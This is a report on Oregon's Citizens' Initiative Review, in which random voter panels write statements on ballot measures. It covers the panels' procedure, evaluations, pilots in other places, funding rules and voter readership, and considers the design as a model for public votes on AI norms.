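# Citizens' initiative reviews as a model for public votes on AI norms

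## What is a Citizens' Initiative Review, and why consider it for AI?

In a Citizens' Initiative Review (CIR), a small panel of randomly selected voters studies a proposed law for several days and then writes a short statement about it for the other voters. The first official review opened in Salem, Oregon, on 9 August 2010. Twenty-four Oregonians spent five days questioning supporters, opponents and witnesses about Measure 73, a proposal for much longer prison sentences for repeat sex offenders and mandatory jail for third-time drunk drivers. They wrote a one-page summary of their conclusions, which the state mailed to every registered voter. Twenty-one of the 24 opposed the measure. It still passed in November with 56.9 percent of the vote, as Gastil and Knobloch record in their *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* on the 2010 reviews.

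Measure 73 was a ballot measure, a proposed law or constitutional change that voters accept or reject directly. In many US states, citizens can draft a measure and collect signatures to put it on the ballot. Before an election, Oregon mails out a voters' pamphlet, an official booklet on the candidates and measures. The panel's page, called the Citizens' Statement, appears in the pamphlet alongside the state's own summaries.

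Organizers chose the 24 panelists at random from the whole voting population and balanced the group by place of residence, age, gender, party, education, ethnicity and likelihood of voting, according to the Citizens' Initiative Review statement on Measure 73. Participation was voluntary. Political scientists use the term "mini-public" for a small group chosen by lot to learn about an issue and deliberate on it. The hope is that the group will resemble the wider public and include nobody who campaigned for a seat.

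The Measure 73 page is an example of what such a group produces. It lists findings with the number of panelists who agreed on each. All 24 agreed that a 1994 law already set minimum sentences of 70 to 300 months for the sex crimes in question. Twenty agreed that the new measure would expose offenders aged 15 to 17 to a 25-year minimum, which they called an unintended consequence. The 21 opponents and the 3 supporters then gave their reasons separately, on the same page, so voters got both sides' cost figures together. The opponents wrote that the measure would require $238 million over ten years, from cuts elsewhere or new taxes. The supporters wrote that it would take one-fifth of one percent of the state's general fund.

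### Why voters might need a briefing

Voters who have followed nothing at all can still choose a candidate by party, but ballot measures have no party labels. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins point out in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* that voters also know even less about most measures than about the leading candidates. The measures are hard to read, too. Ballotpedia's *2025 statewide ballot measures written at the highest reading level* reports that the 30 statewide measures of 2025 required an average of 21 years of education, roughly a doctorate. That score is based on syllables, words and sentences, so it reflects clumsy prose rather than the difficulty of the policy. Citizens also have weak incentives to study politics, as the economist Anthony Downs emphasized in 1957, and *ballot box representation* argues that those incentives are even weaker for ballot measures.

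California voters face fourteen statewide propositions in November 2026, the most since 2016. One would impose a one-time tax on billionaires' assets, and business groups sponsored two others to counter it if it passes, so voters have to understand all three to be sure what a vote on any one of them will do. Baldassare and Klaus (2026), in *Affordability Is the Top Issue on California's November Ballot*, expect a "tidal wave" of television commercials, social media posts and mail from the campaigns. Oregon's legislators heard a similar worry in 2009, when witnesses presented the CIR to them as a supplement to the narrow official summaries and an alternative to the heated claims of paid advertising.

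Some political scientists find this less alarming because voters can take shortcuts. Arthur Lupia studied California votes on insurance reform and found that poorly informed voters could manage complex choices by following endorsements. A policyholder may only need to know that the insurance industry opposes a measure. But the shortcut only works for voters who have heard about the endorsement and know what the endorser wants. Burnett and McCubbins examined three measures in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common nor Wisdom* and report that voters made limited use of endorsements.

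An exit poll from San Diego also gives some reason to doubt that supplying facts improves votes. In November 2008, Burnett and colleagues interviewed 1,002 voters about Proposition 7, which would have required California utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. They compared what people wanted from energy policy with how they had voted. Most votes matched the voter's stated preference, and people who knew the basic facts of the measure were no more likely to vote in line with their preference than people who knew none of them. Most of the mismatches came from supporters of renewable energy who voted no, which fits an older idea that people vote against measures they don't understand.

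The poll is limited evidence. The sample came from one city, and 72 percent of the respondents over 25 had a college degree, about twice the city's share. Burnett and colleagues also acknowledge that a supporter of renewable energy might have voted no because she understood Proposition 7 and thought it was a bad law. Still, the poll suggests that a briefing could teach voters something without helping them vote as they would wish.

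### From citizens' juries to ballot measures

The CIR descends from the citizens' jury, which the American political scientist Ned Crosby invented. The Jefferson Center's *our history* dates the idea to 1971, when Crosby was writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. According to the podcast Facilitating Public Deliberation, he was troubled by moral relativism and wanted to see what ordinary people would conclude if they reasoned through an issue together. Gastil (2022) writes in *Ned Crosby, 1936-2022* that Crosby came to believe a randomly selected body of citizens was better placed to answer moral policy questions, such as those about the Vietnam War, than a skilled technocrat or a wise philosopher. So the procedure began as a way to handle moral disagreement and only later became a tool for explaining tax bonds and sentencing rules.

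Crosby founded the Jefferson Center in 1974 to develop the method. Peter Dienel developed a very similar design, the planning cell, in Germany at about the same time, but Crosby didn't learn of it until ten years later. The early juries advised officials, who could ignore the advice. According to an interview in the online magazine Shareable, the center had hoped that well-reasoned recommendations would carry more weight than they did.

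In 1992 Crosby convened a jury to compare the two candidates in a US Senate race, this time for the benefit of voters. The Internal Revenue Service ruled that this was campaigning, and therefore inappropriate for a nonpartisan nonprofit. Participedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2012) recounts that in 1999 Michael Lowry, a former governor of Washington State, proposed that citizens' juries evaluate ballot initiatives instead. Crosby and his wife, Pat Benn, had spent two years working on panels on candidates, but they decided to switch to initiatives during a half-hour lunch break.

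Washington never adopted the idea, but two Oregon activists, Tyrone Reitman and Elliot Shuford, took it up, and their state adopted it for a trial in 2010 and permanently in 2011. Gastil (2014) observes in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* that state legislators often regard initiatives as an intrusion on their own power to set budgets and make laws. This helped the proposal, because it gave legislators a motive to welcome panels that would scrutinize initiatives.

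John Gastil, a communication scholar at Pennsylvania State University, proposed citizen panels for elections in a 2000 book and has since led much of the research on whether they work, with funding from the National Science Foundation. That research is detailed and includes unflattering results. But Gastil is both the idea's main evaluator and one of its originators, which is a reason to look closely at each study's methods.

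### Who deliberates and who decides

A government that wants the public to settle a question can hold a vote. Each vote counts equally, and people decide based on whatever they happen to know.

It can instead hand the question to a mini-public. In Australia, according to Participedia, citizens' juries have decided how a city or local council should spend its budget. In other cases the group recommends and elected politicians decide. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, for instance, recommends policies to parliament, as Future Hindsight's *Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review* explains. In both arrangements, only the panel members have studied the question, and the rest of the public doesn't vote on the outcome. If the panel reaches an unexpected conclusion, everyone else must trust that the evidence supports it. A small panel can also miss some groups by chance. A purely random draw of 24 people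 would include nobody from a 2 percent minority about six times in ten.

In a CIR, a panel studies a ballot measure and reports on it, but the whole electorate decides, and each panelist has one vote like anyone else. Gastil (2017), in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*, says the CIR differs from almost all other mini-publics because its purpose is to influence the wider electorate directly, whereas most of the others deliver a judgment or offer a glimpse of what a more reflective public would think. Voters passed Measure 73 after the panel had opposed it 21 to 3, which is the clearest demonstration that the panel has no power beyond persuasion.

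The result is a hybrid in which a small panel deliberates and all voters decide, each with an equal vote. The panel might help voters in two ways. *Vicarious Deliberation* (Gastil, Richards and Knobloch, 2014) describes a voter who briefly deliberates in her own head, using the panel's findings and arguments. A voter could also see that the panel split 21 to 3 and follow the majority. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the CIR as a "trusted information proxy", meaning a source that voters rely on because they trust it, without checking its reasoning. A voter who follows the tally replaces a party's or a lobby's endorsement with that of 24 strangers, which may well be an improvement, but she learns less about the measure than a voter who works through the arguments.

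The drawback of this equality is that a briefing helps only the people who read it, whereas a mini-public with the power to decide does not depend on readers. Gastil and Knobloch found that most Oregon voters in 2010 did not read the briefing.

### Votes on how AI should behave

A company that builds a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot should respond when a user asks for the lethal dose of a common medicine, asks for its opinion on abortion, or describes a plan to hurt somebody. Each of these decisions sets an AI norm, a rule about how an AI system should behave. Developers write norms down as instructions and train the system on examples and feedback until its behavior mostly conforms. In this report, AI value-setting means the whole process of choosing the norms and giving them to the system. Engineers can test whether a chatbot follows a norm, but they can't use those tests to determine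 which norm it should follow. A nurse and the parent of a depressed teenager may want different answers to the medicine question without either making a technical mistake.

If the public is to have a say in AI norms, someone must first decide whether to collect raw or informed preferences. A raw preference is what a person would choose now, without special information or discussion, and an informed preference is what the person chooses after receiving balanced information or deliberating. Suppose pollsters ask whether a chatbot should alert the emergency services whenever a user mentions suicide, and most people say yes. Some of them might change their minds on learning how many false alarms to expect, or that frightened users may stop confiding in the chatbot, while others would still say yes.

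The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk measured such a gap in laboratory experiments, which Gastil describes in his essay on partisan cues. Participants chose between two hypothetical presidential candidates while information appeared and disappeared on a screen. Afterwards they received all the information on both candidates and plenty of time to reconsider. About seven in ten stood by their first vote, which is not very impressive, since a coin toss would have matched the reconsidered choice half the time. The figure is for candidates and cannot be applied to AI norms, but there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller gap on an unfamiliar question.

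Raw preferences still have advantages. They are cheap to collect from millions of people, and they require no briefing that someone could slant. Informed preferences also aren't necessarily correct. Gastil concedes that a society with plural values has no independent arbiter to say which of two political judgments is better. The case for informed preferences rests on the more modest claim that people who have never thought about a question may give an answer they would disown a day later.

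An opinion poll gathers the raw preferences of many people, while an ordinary mini-public gathers the informed preferences of a few. A CIR tries to bring voters somewhat closer to those informed preferences before they vote. For AI, this would mean adding an Oregon-style panel and statement before a public vote on an AI norm. Such votes are plausible. Baldassare and Klaus report that AI regulation is missing from California's 2026 ballot because child-safety advocates and OpenAI agreed to work together instead of submitting rival initiatives, and that the state gathers residents' views on AI by other means.

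Whether a review layer would be worth the trouble depends on two questions. The first is whether voters notice the briefing, learn from it and sometimes vote differently because of it. Researchers have been surveying voters about this since 2010. The second is whether those effects would carry over to votes on AI norms, which might have no official pamphlet, no settled electorate, and no yes-or-no text that stays the same until voting day.

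## How does a review work, from choosing the measure to printing the statement?

Before voters see the finished page, somebody has to choose a measure, recruit two dozen strangers and help them agree on a text within a few days. Oregon's legislators set the main steps by law in 2011 and have amended them since. The current rules are in sections 250.137 to 250.149 of the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* (2023). They leave much open, and Healthy Democracy, the nonprofit that designed and ran the Oregon panels, worked out most of what happens during the panels' meetings.

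### Who picks the measure and the panelists

An 11-member Citizens' Initiative Review Commission is responsible for the reviews. Former panelists hold six seats and former moderators hold two. The governor fills the other three on the recommendation of party leaders in the state Senate. Those three members have each served as the neutral member of a committee that writes a measure's official explanatory statement. The original act, *Chapter 365 Oregon Laws 2011* (2011), gave moderators and panelists four seats each, but the Oregon Legislature later gave panelists a majority. No seats are reserved for elected officials or subject experts.

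Before a general election, the commission chooses one or more measures to review. It can choose only measures that reached the ballot by petition, so panels never review proposals from the legislature. It must consider a measure's effect on public finances, whether the measure would amend the state constitution, and whether there is enough money for a review (without it, the commission may not hold reviews at all). It can also add its own criteria. Legislators didn't rank the criteria, so the commission has wide discretion over which measures panels review.

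Each panel has 18 to 24 members. The commission must draw them from a sample that gives every voter, as far as practicable, a similar chance of selection. It must then match the panel to the electorate by place of residence, party, voting history and age, in that order of priority. Balancing by gender and ethnicity is optional, though organizers have done it. *Did They Deliberate?* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, 2013) reports that Healthy Democracy invited about 10,000 voters for the two panels of 2010 and picked 24 panelists and five alternates for each. Late cancellations left slight imbalances.

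The lottery determines only who gets an invitation. People who agree to spend a week on a sentencing law presumably like politics more than people who throw the letter away. Matching by voting history partly corrects for this by keeping habitual voters from filling every seat, but organizers can't match people on traits they haven't recorded.

The commission pays panelists for each day and covers their travel, which makes it easier for them to take the time off. Legislators originally based the daily rate on the average weekly wage but later let the commission set the amount. The 2011 act called for five consecutive days and at least 25 hours of work. Legislators later loosened this to three to five consecutive days and at least 24 hours, unless the commission decides otherwise. Oregon's panels met for five days in 2010 and 2012, three and a half in 2014 and four in 2016.

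The commission also hires two moderators for each panel, who must have experience in mediation and complete a training course.

### From testimony to text

The measure's chief petitioners name two people to argue for it, and the commission names two to argue against it. Both sides get equal time unless a majority of panelists decides otherwise. If the petitioners name nobody in time, the commission may find two supporters, so a campaign can't stop a review by not taking part.

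The 2012 panels followed a Monday-to-Friday timetable, which Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues set out in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*:

- **Monday:** introduction to the review and the measure
- **Tuesday:** presentations and rebuttals by the two sides
- **Wednesday:** witnesses, and work in small groups
- **Thursday:** final presentations, then drafting of the key findings
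- **Friday:** drafting of the arguments for and against, a review of the whole page, and a press conference

In 2010 the first day included a practice run on an unrelated subject. Moderators asked the panelists to stay "in learning mode", which meant hearing the evidence before taking a side.

The panelists had some control over whom they heard. In 2012 Healthy Democracy worked with the advocates to list possible witnesses, and the panelists chose from the list based on what they still needed to know.

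After most presentations in 2010, the panelists broke into small groups. They usually spoke in turn before open discussion, so that quiet members were heard before talkative ones could take over. Each group listed the speaker's main claims and its remaining questions. The full panel then combined the lists and put the questions to the advocates and witnesses. The panel repeated this process all week, taking electronic votes along the way, until it had a set of claims it considered strong and reliable. A claim became a Key Finding only if more than a simple majority of the panel thought it both relevant and accurate.

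The method depends on somebody bringing evidence. Supporters of Measure 73, the 2010 sentencing proposal, told the panel that every dollar spent on incarceration saves the state four dollars, but they never backed this up. Critics later showed a chart on which the net saving was three cents. *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation* (Rountree, 2021) uses two Oregon panels to examine the difficulty ordinary citizens have in evaluating competing expert claims. The Measure 73 panelists couldn't properly weigh the claim about savings, and neither figure appeared on their page. They did better with the measure's wording, which they could read and question people about. They found, for example, that it would cover some cases of "sexting", or sending sexually explicit text messages.

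In the last phase the panelists divide into supporters and opponents, and each group writes its side's argument. Before the panel files anything, the advocates may comment on the argument for their own side and on the key findings. The panel can revise its text in response but doesn't have to. The statute gives advocates no right to comment on the other side's argument at this stage, even to point out a mistake.

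By February of the year after the election, the moderators and two members of each panel must meet to evaluate the procedure and report to the commission, which publishes their reports. They also appoint former moderators and panelists to the commission at these meetings.

### What goes on the page

Oregon's legislators set limits on the statement but left most of its content to the panel. In the Oregon Revised Statutes, *ORS 250.141 Citizen panel statements* allows up to 250 words each for an argument for the measure, an argument against it, a set of key findings, and any "additional policy considerations" that at least three-quarters of the panel support. If the panel is unanimous, the sentence "No panelist took this position" replaces the missing argument. The panel must summarize its key findings impartially and may show how many members agreed with them.

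Oregon's secretary of state, who publishes the voters' pamphlet, decides the size and placement of the panel's statement but must make it clearly distinct from the other arguments there. The secretary adds up to 150 words describing the process and a disclaimer whose wording the legislature set. It states that the opinions are the panelists' and "NOT official opinions or positions" of Oregon, and that the panel is not a judge of whether a measure is legal or constitutional.

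The Citizens' Initiative Review statement on Measure 73 came out before these rules were permanent, but it already had most of the parts. It lists five key findings under a heading that presents them as the statement of a majority of the panel, and each finding has a count of the panelists who agreed with it. In a "shared agreement statement", the panelists say they tried to examine both sides without bias. The opponents' argument is labeled "position taken by 21 of 24 panelists" and gives four reasons. The three supporters give six reasons and a short summary.

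The counts can alert a careful reader to findings that may reflect one side's argument. All 24 panelists agreed on what the existing sentencing law provided. Only 19 agreed that Oregon spent over 10.9 percent of its general fund on corrections, a larger share than any other state, although one can look that up. Twenty-one agreed that mandatory minimum sentences had not proven a significant deterrent. The same number opposed the measure, and the three supporters wrote on the same page that statistics show mandatory sentencing reduces violent crime. The finding on deterrence therefore looks very much like the majority's side of the argument.

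Later panels used other formats:

| | Measure 73 (2010) | Measure 90 (2014) | Measure 97 (2016) | Portland housing bond (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mandatory sentences | Top-two primary elections | Corporate tax | Affordable housing |
| Panel | 24 voters, 5 days | 19 voters, 3.5 days | 20 voters, 4 days | 20 voters, 4 days |
| Key findings | 5, with a count for each | 8, all with "supermajority" support | 9, in order of importance | 8, in order of importance |
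| Reasons for and against | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Panel's vote | 3 for, 21 against | 5 for, 14 against | 11 for, 9 against | Not shown |

Measure 90 would have replaced Oregon's party primaries with a single primary open to all voters, from which the top two candidates would advance to the general election. The review's statement on it gives no vote counts for the findings, only a note that a supermajority agreed to them all. Readers therefore can't tell unanimous findings from disputed ones, and some were surely open to dispute. The findings include the supporters' claim that the measure would increase competition in primaries and the opponents' claim that it would reduce choice in the general election, both in almost the same words as in the arguments for and against the measure.

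Another 2014 panel reviewed Measure 92, on labels for genetically engineered food. One of the panel's key findings, that if genetically engineered salmon goes on sale "we should label them," is an opinion about what the law should be. Legislators had asked for impartial findings, but the state prints the panel's text unedited, so impartiality depends on the panelists, the moderators and what the advocates notice in the draft.

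By 2016 the panel was ranking its findings, starting with what it thought voters most needed to know. The top finding for Measure 97 was a plain description of the proposal, a change to the minimum tax on corporations with more than $25 million in Oregon sales. Each side also closed with the values it saw at stake. Both named fairness, along with responsibility and accountability for the supporters and efficiency and transparency for the opponents. The panel's 11 to 9 split moved to a line in brackets at the end of each argument.

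The Portland panel of 2018 studied a regional measure, so the statute on state measures didn't apply to it. Its members divided every argument into a "finding" and a reason why "this is important". One finding was that the average renter in the area earned $17.84 an hour, while an average two-bedroom apartment required $25.58. They wrote that this was important because full-time workers deserve access to affordable housing. The 2014 statements often mixed facts with judgments, while the Portland format makes it easier to accept the wage figures without accepting the conclusion. The panel presented the strongest reasons on both sides but didn't print its own vote, a choice researchers and organizers have argued about.

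### How well the panels deliberated

The law that authorized the 2010 trial required an evaluation and expired after that year's election. Three researchers sat through each week and graded every part of the agenda as it happened. They gave the panelists daily questionnaires, kept the written evidence and had recordings of the sessions transcribed. The organizers let them record the writing of the statements but kept them out of the room in case their presence disturbed the work.

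Knobloch and colleagues summed this up by grading the panels on ten criteria, with C meaning barely adequate. The panels earned only As and Bs. Both got an A for weighing the pros and cons, giving everyone an equal chance to take part, considering different views and reaching decisions without coercion. The grades in the B range were for learning the basic facts, understanding the information and examining the underlying values.

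The problem with how reviews handled values lay mainly in the agenda. On the first evening, panelists chose the broad issues they would use to sort the week's claims, and they couldn't revise them afterwards. A panelist on Measure 73 complained that they had chosen "with little information behind us" and that some of the issues no longer seemed important. A review of an AI norm would need to fix this, because disagreement over how a chatbot should treat a desperate user is likely to be mostly about values.

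The researchers took into account how other public forums perform when they graded the panels, and they gave credit when a panel corrected an early problem later in the week. They also discussed their grades after each session to reach a shared view, so the scorecard can't show how closely independent observers would have agreed. Another reason for caution is that Gastil helped originate the idea. Knobloch and colleagues disclose that he had joined Ned Crosby in testifying about a similar process to Washington's legislature. The evaluation also had high stakes. Elliot Shuford, who helped bring the CIR to Oregon, told the researchers that without it the chances of passing the permanent law "would have been very slim".

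The panelists' own answers are some check on the grades. At the end of the week, all of them said they had heard enough to make an informed decision about the statement. On the Measure 73 panel, 21 of 24 said on all five days that they'd had enough opportunity to speak. But people who have just given a week to a project have reasons to think well of it, so their complaints are probably more revealing. Some felt the moderators treated them like children by repeating instructions. They also resented the lead advocate for the measure, who told them more than once that they couldn't understand it without extensive legal training. His side closed with a long slide show of car crash victims, which one panelist called "scare tactics".

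Thursday, when the panel starts to draft its findings, seems to be the hardest day. By that day in 2010, it was clear that most of the Measure 73 panel would oppose the measure, and one panelist reported that she "rarely" felt respected that day. Tempers were still short on Friday morning, when one member accused another of "dissing" the group's work, although the two later had lunch together. Knobloch and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of the two panels of 2012, which reviewed Measure 85, on corporate tax refunds. The researchers asked panelists every day how often they felt pressure to agree with something they weren't sure about. On Monday, one of the 24 members answered "occasionally" and the rest answered "never" or "rarely". By Thursday, nine answered "occasionally" or "often".

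The 2012 grades again ran from B to A and were higher in many areas than in 2010. Knobloch and colleagues credit better discussion of values and more feedback from advocates on the drafts, which they think helps protect a panel from groupthink. At least half of each panel said they had arrived undecided. The researchers asked only at the end of the week, to avoid nudging anyone into an early position, so the figure relies on panelists' memory.

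### Whether the statements are accurate

In the same evaluation, the researchers looked for the basis of each claim in the two 2012 statements. They concluded that all the key findings and additional policy considerations had support in the testimony, the documents or the text of the measures. A few claims in the arguments for and against had no such support, but the researchers considered them reasonable conclusions to draw from somebody's values. They objected to one sentence, in the argument against private casinos, where the panelists had written that the "social impact" on Oregon's culture was "at risk". The sentence makes little sense because an impact can't really be at risk.

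This is a good result, but the standard is modest. A claim passes if a witness made it or a document contained it, even if the witness was wrong. The 2016 statement on Measure 97, for example, contains two claims that can't both be right, though both could have come straight from the evidence. One key finding is a law professor's estimate that shareholders and investors would probably bear 75 percent of the tax. The opponents write that the official estimate assumes consumers would bear 50 percent and that nobody can determine the real figure.

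### What kind of text it is

In *The Genre of Deliberative Guidance*, Drury and Rountree (2023) compared 16 statements from Oregon and other states, written between 2008 and 2018, to see what they have in common as pieces of writing. They argue that the format encourages readers to reason for themselves. Readers go through roughly the same stages as the panel did, with the facts first and the competing arguments afterwards. The statement has no concluding paragraph, so readers have to decide which points matter most. They also get mixed signals about how far to trust it, because the introduction describes the panelists as a balanced random sample who deliberated for days but notes that the state doesn't endorse their opinions.

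They also noticed that panelists tend to write the findings with certainty, using words like "will" and "shall", and the arguments further down the page more cautiously, using "could" and "may". There are exceptions, such as the Measure 97 panel's finding that the tax "could hurt" companies with slim margins.

In 11 of the 16 statements, the panels gave as many reasons for the measure as against it, and in four more the difference was one. The exception is Measure 73, with six reasons in favor and four against (Drury and Rountree's table reverses these numbers). Lists of equal length keep readers from judging a measure by counting bullet points. But a group with three good reasons may feel it has to come up with a fourth because the other side has four, as Drury and Rountree point out, and readers can't tell which reason was added to match.

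They used close reading and tested no readers, so they can show that the page gives a patient voter something to think about, but not that voters use it that way. A voter in a hurry can still look for the panel's vote, if the page prints it, and skip the rest.

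## Where has it been tried, and what has become of it in Oregon?

Oregon voters have had few chances to read a citizens' panel's review of a ballot measure. Healthy Democracy tested the procedure with an unofficial panel in 2008, and in 2009 the legislature passed a law allowing a trial at the next general election. One panel reviewed Measure 73, and a week later, in August 2010, a second reviewed Measure 74, which would have allowed medical marijuana dispensaries. In 2011 legislators made the reviews permanent and created a commission to run them.

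Two more panels met in 2012, on private casinos and corporate tax refunds, and another two in 2014, on top-two primaries and labels for genetically engineered food. Only one met in 2016, on the corporate tax in Measure 97, and it was probably the last official panel. Oregon held seven official panels over four elections, not counting the 2018 Portland panel, which worked outside the state statute.

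By 2024 the Citizens' Statement was missing from the pamphlet. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Voters' Pamphlet* (2024) lists the contents for each measure: the ballot title, an estimate of the financial impact, the full text, an explanatory statement, and arguments from supporters and opponents. Two of that year's five measures came from citizens' petitions, so a panel could have reviewed them. One of these, Measure 118, would have raised the minimum tax on large corporations and paid the proceeds to residents. It closely resembled the tax that the 2016 panel had studied. The pamphlet devoted about 30 pages to it and warned that the state had not checked the arguments for accuracy. A one-page summary by people with no part in the campaign would have been useful.

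### Panels in other places

Healthy Democracy and its partners tried the design in four other US states between 2014 and 2018, and university researchers tested it in Switzerland and Finland.

| Place and year | Question before the voters | Organizers | Main route to voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2014 | Labels for genetically engineered food | Healthy Democracy | News coverage and the internet |
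| Phoenix, Arizona, 2014 | City employees' pensions | Healthy Democracy and Arizona State University's Morrison Institute | News coverage and the internet |
| Arizona, 2016 | Legal marijuana | Healthy Democracy and the Morrison Institute | News coverage and the internet |
| Massachusetts, 2016 and 2018 | Legal marijuana; limits on patients per nurse | Healthy Democracy, Tufts University and state representative Jonathan Hecht | News coverage and the internet |
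| California, 2018 | Local rent control | Healthy Democracy | News coverage and the internet |
| Sion, Switzerland, 2019 | Affordable housing | University of Geneva researchers, with the city | Mail |
| Korsholm, Finland, 2019 | Merger with the neighboring city of Vaasa | Finnish university researchers, with the municipality | Mail |

All of these were pilots. The votes were official, but no law required anyone to convene the panels or publish what they wrote. Sion and Korsholm came closest to Oregon's arrangement, because the local authorities cooperated and each panel's statement reached voters at home. Korsholm's vote was an advisory referendum on the municipality's own future. In Sion, the housing question was on a national ballot, but only the town's voters received the panel's statement. The Swiss researchers ran another panel in Geneva in 2021.

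The pilots in Colorado, Arizona, Massachusetts and California had trouble reaching voters. All four states publish official voter guides, but the panels had no legal right to space in them. Oregon's legislators had given panels that right. A panel without it has to pay for its own mailing or hope that newspapers cover it. Mailing is affordable in Korsholm, which has about 19,000 inhabitants, but California had nearly 20 million registered voters in 2018. At, say, 50 cents a letter, one mailing to all of them would have cost almost $10 million.

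In October 2018, Massachusetts legislators were considering a proposal to print Citizens' Statements in the state's voter guide, much as Oregon had done, but they didn't pass it.

Legislators can have respectable reasons to hesitate. The state would be giving official space to about 20 unelected people, and if it copied Oregon, it would print their text unedited, including any lapse like the 2014 opinion about salmon labels. Legislators may also worry that a panel will endorse a measure they dislike.

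Money was the other difficulty. Donors and research funders will pay to test a promising idea, but somebody else has to pay for reviews in later elections. Healthy Democracy has since organized panels that advise city governments, including one in 2022 on the future of the fairgrounds in Petaluma, California. A city that commissions a panel wants the advice and has a budget for it. The benefits of a Citizens' Statement are spread across the whole electorate, so no single voter has much reason to pay for one.

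### No money, no review

Oregon provided an official page for the panels' statements, but its legislators never gave the commission a permanent source of money. They allowed it to collect contributions, though not from political committees or from company or union treasuries. This protects the panels from the suspicion that a campaign has bought the statement. It also excludes many of the groups that spend the most on ballot measures, so the commission relies largely on foundations and individual donors. A review of an AI norm would raise the same problem, since AI developers would be among the richest and least suitable potential donors.

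Oregon law also bars reviews when the commission is short of money. Section 250.149 of the state's statutes, reprinted in Public.Law's *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels*, requires the commission to determine, at least four months before a general election, whether its account holds enough for all of its work. That includes running the panels, evaluating them afterwards and paying for the statements' space in the voters' pamphlet. The panels go ahead if there is enough money. Otherwise, the commission may not convene panels or submit statements for that election, although it can try again two years later.

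The rule makes some sense, because it stops the commission from recruiting two dozen people and then finding that it can't pay them or print what they wrote. But the timing makes fundraising harder. In 2026 the general election fell on 3 November, so the commission had to decide by 3 July. Petitioners had until 2 July to hand in their signatures (Maldonado, 2026, *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won’t make it onto the November ballot*), and the state then had to verify them. Donors therefore had to commit before anyone could be sure which measures would be on the ballot.

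A donor who first hears of a controversial measure in August, when the campaigns are getting louder, is too late to save that year's reviews. But the early date also makes it harder to fund a panel in the hope of damaging a particular measure, because donors don't yet know which measure it will study.

In a year without official reviews, a private group could still hold its own panel, as the organizers of the pilots did, but it would have no right to the place in the voters' pamphlet given to the Citizens' Statement.

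The commission can legally exist for years without any panels meeting, so Oregon can have a permanent review procedure without holding reviews. A long pause creates a membership problem, however, because the seats reserved for former panelists and moderators are filled at evaluation meetings, which don't take place when no panels meet.

### The attempt to abolish the commission

In January 2023, state representative Kevin Mannix tried to remove the procedure from Oregon law through *House Bill 2125*, which would have repealed every section on the commission and its panels, including the funding rule.

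Abolition was the last of eight changes in the bill's summary. Several of the others would have made petitioning easier. Paid signature gatherers would no longer have had to register or complete training, and petitioners could have used their own signature forms for a fee of $5 a sheet. The bill would also have ended the official estimates of what each measure would cost. Together, these changes would probably have given voters more measures to decide on and less official information about each one.

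The bill gives no reason for abolishing the commission, and it seems more like a general repeal of rules on ballot measures than a judgment on the panels. Open States (2023), a website that tracks state legislation, shows that the House referred the bill to the Rules Committee on 11 January and that it was still in committee when the session ended on 25 June. The commission survived, but without a recorded vote, the bill's failure gives little indication of how many legislators would have defended the commission.

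### A ballot with nothing to review

Full funding would not have been enough to hold a review in 2026, because panels need a petitioned measure to review. At the end of June, Maldonado reported that only one citizen petition was on track for November, fewer than in previous election cycles. The Oregon Secretary of State later found that the petition, IP 28, did not have enough valid signatures to qualify, so no citizen initiative reached the November ballot.

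Voters still vote on other measures, and legislators have been taking a larger part in describing these to them. Normally the attorney general's office drafts a measure's ballot title, the short official description on the ballot, and revises it after public comment. A committee of five writes the longer explanatory statement in the voters' pamphlet. Supporters and opponents have two seats each, and those four members choose a neutral fifth. If they can't agree, the secretary of state chooses the fifth.

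A special committee of legislators drafted the titles for three measures on the 2024 ballot. The Oregon Legislative Assembly (2025) then considered a bill to have a joint legislative committee write both the title and the explanatory statement for certain measures, including laws from that year's session that citizens might challenge by petition. The bill stalled in the Senate Rules Committee. A narrower act from the Oregon Legislative Assembly (2026) assigned a joint committee to write the explanatory statement for a single measure at a special election. A citizen panel couldn't have reviewed that measure, because the statute provides for panels only before general elections.

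On 1 December 2026, Democrats on a Senate interim committee advanced another proposal, Legislative Concept 2217. It would change how ballot titles and explanatory statements are written for measures that legislators refer to voters and for referendums, in which citizens petition for a vote on a law the legislature has passed. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Dems seek more control over ballot referrals* (2026) reports that the proposal would give lawmakers more control over how these measures are presented to voters, and that lawmakers will consider it when the 2027 session begins in January.

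Under the proposal, legislators would not write the Citizens' Statement, which is a separate text. But if they take over the explanatory statements for some measures, fewer people will serve as the neutral committee member and so qualify for the governor's three seats on the commission.

It would also strengthen the case for a description that legislators don't control, because when citizens challenge a law, the lawmakers who passed it have an interest in how the pamphlet explains it. A panel of voters has no such stake, but it could review a referendum only if the vote took place at a general election and the commission had found the money by early July.

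## How many voters notice the statement and read it?

By 2012 about half of Oregon's voters had heard of the reviews, and a little over four in ten said they had read at least one Citizens' Statement before voting. Both shares were lower in 2010, and neither changed much after 2012. The figures come from telephone surveys near the end of each campaign. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a slide presentation on the Oregon Legislature's website, gives the results for people who had already filled in their ballots:

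| | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read at least one statement | 29% | 43% | 44% |
| Knew of the review but read no statement | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| Had not heard of the review | 60% | 48% | 46% |
| People who had already voted | 68 | 250 | 200 |
| Everyone surveyed | 1,991 | 800 | 600 |
| Dates | 30 August to 1 November | Final two weeks | Final week |
| Response rate | 9% | 4% | 3% |

In 2012 and 2014, about four in five voters who had heard of the reviews had read at least one. Many people learn that the reviews exist only when they come across the page, so they often notice and read it at the same time, which helps explain the high share. A bigger problem than voters skipping the statement is that half of the electorate never notices it.

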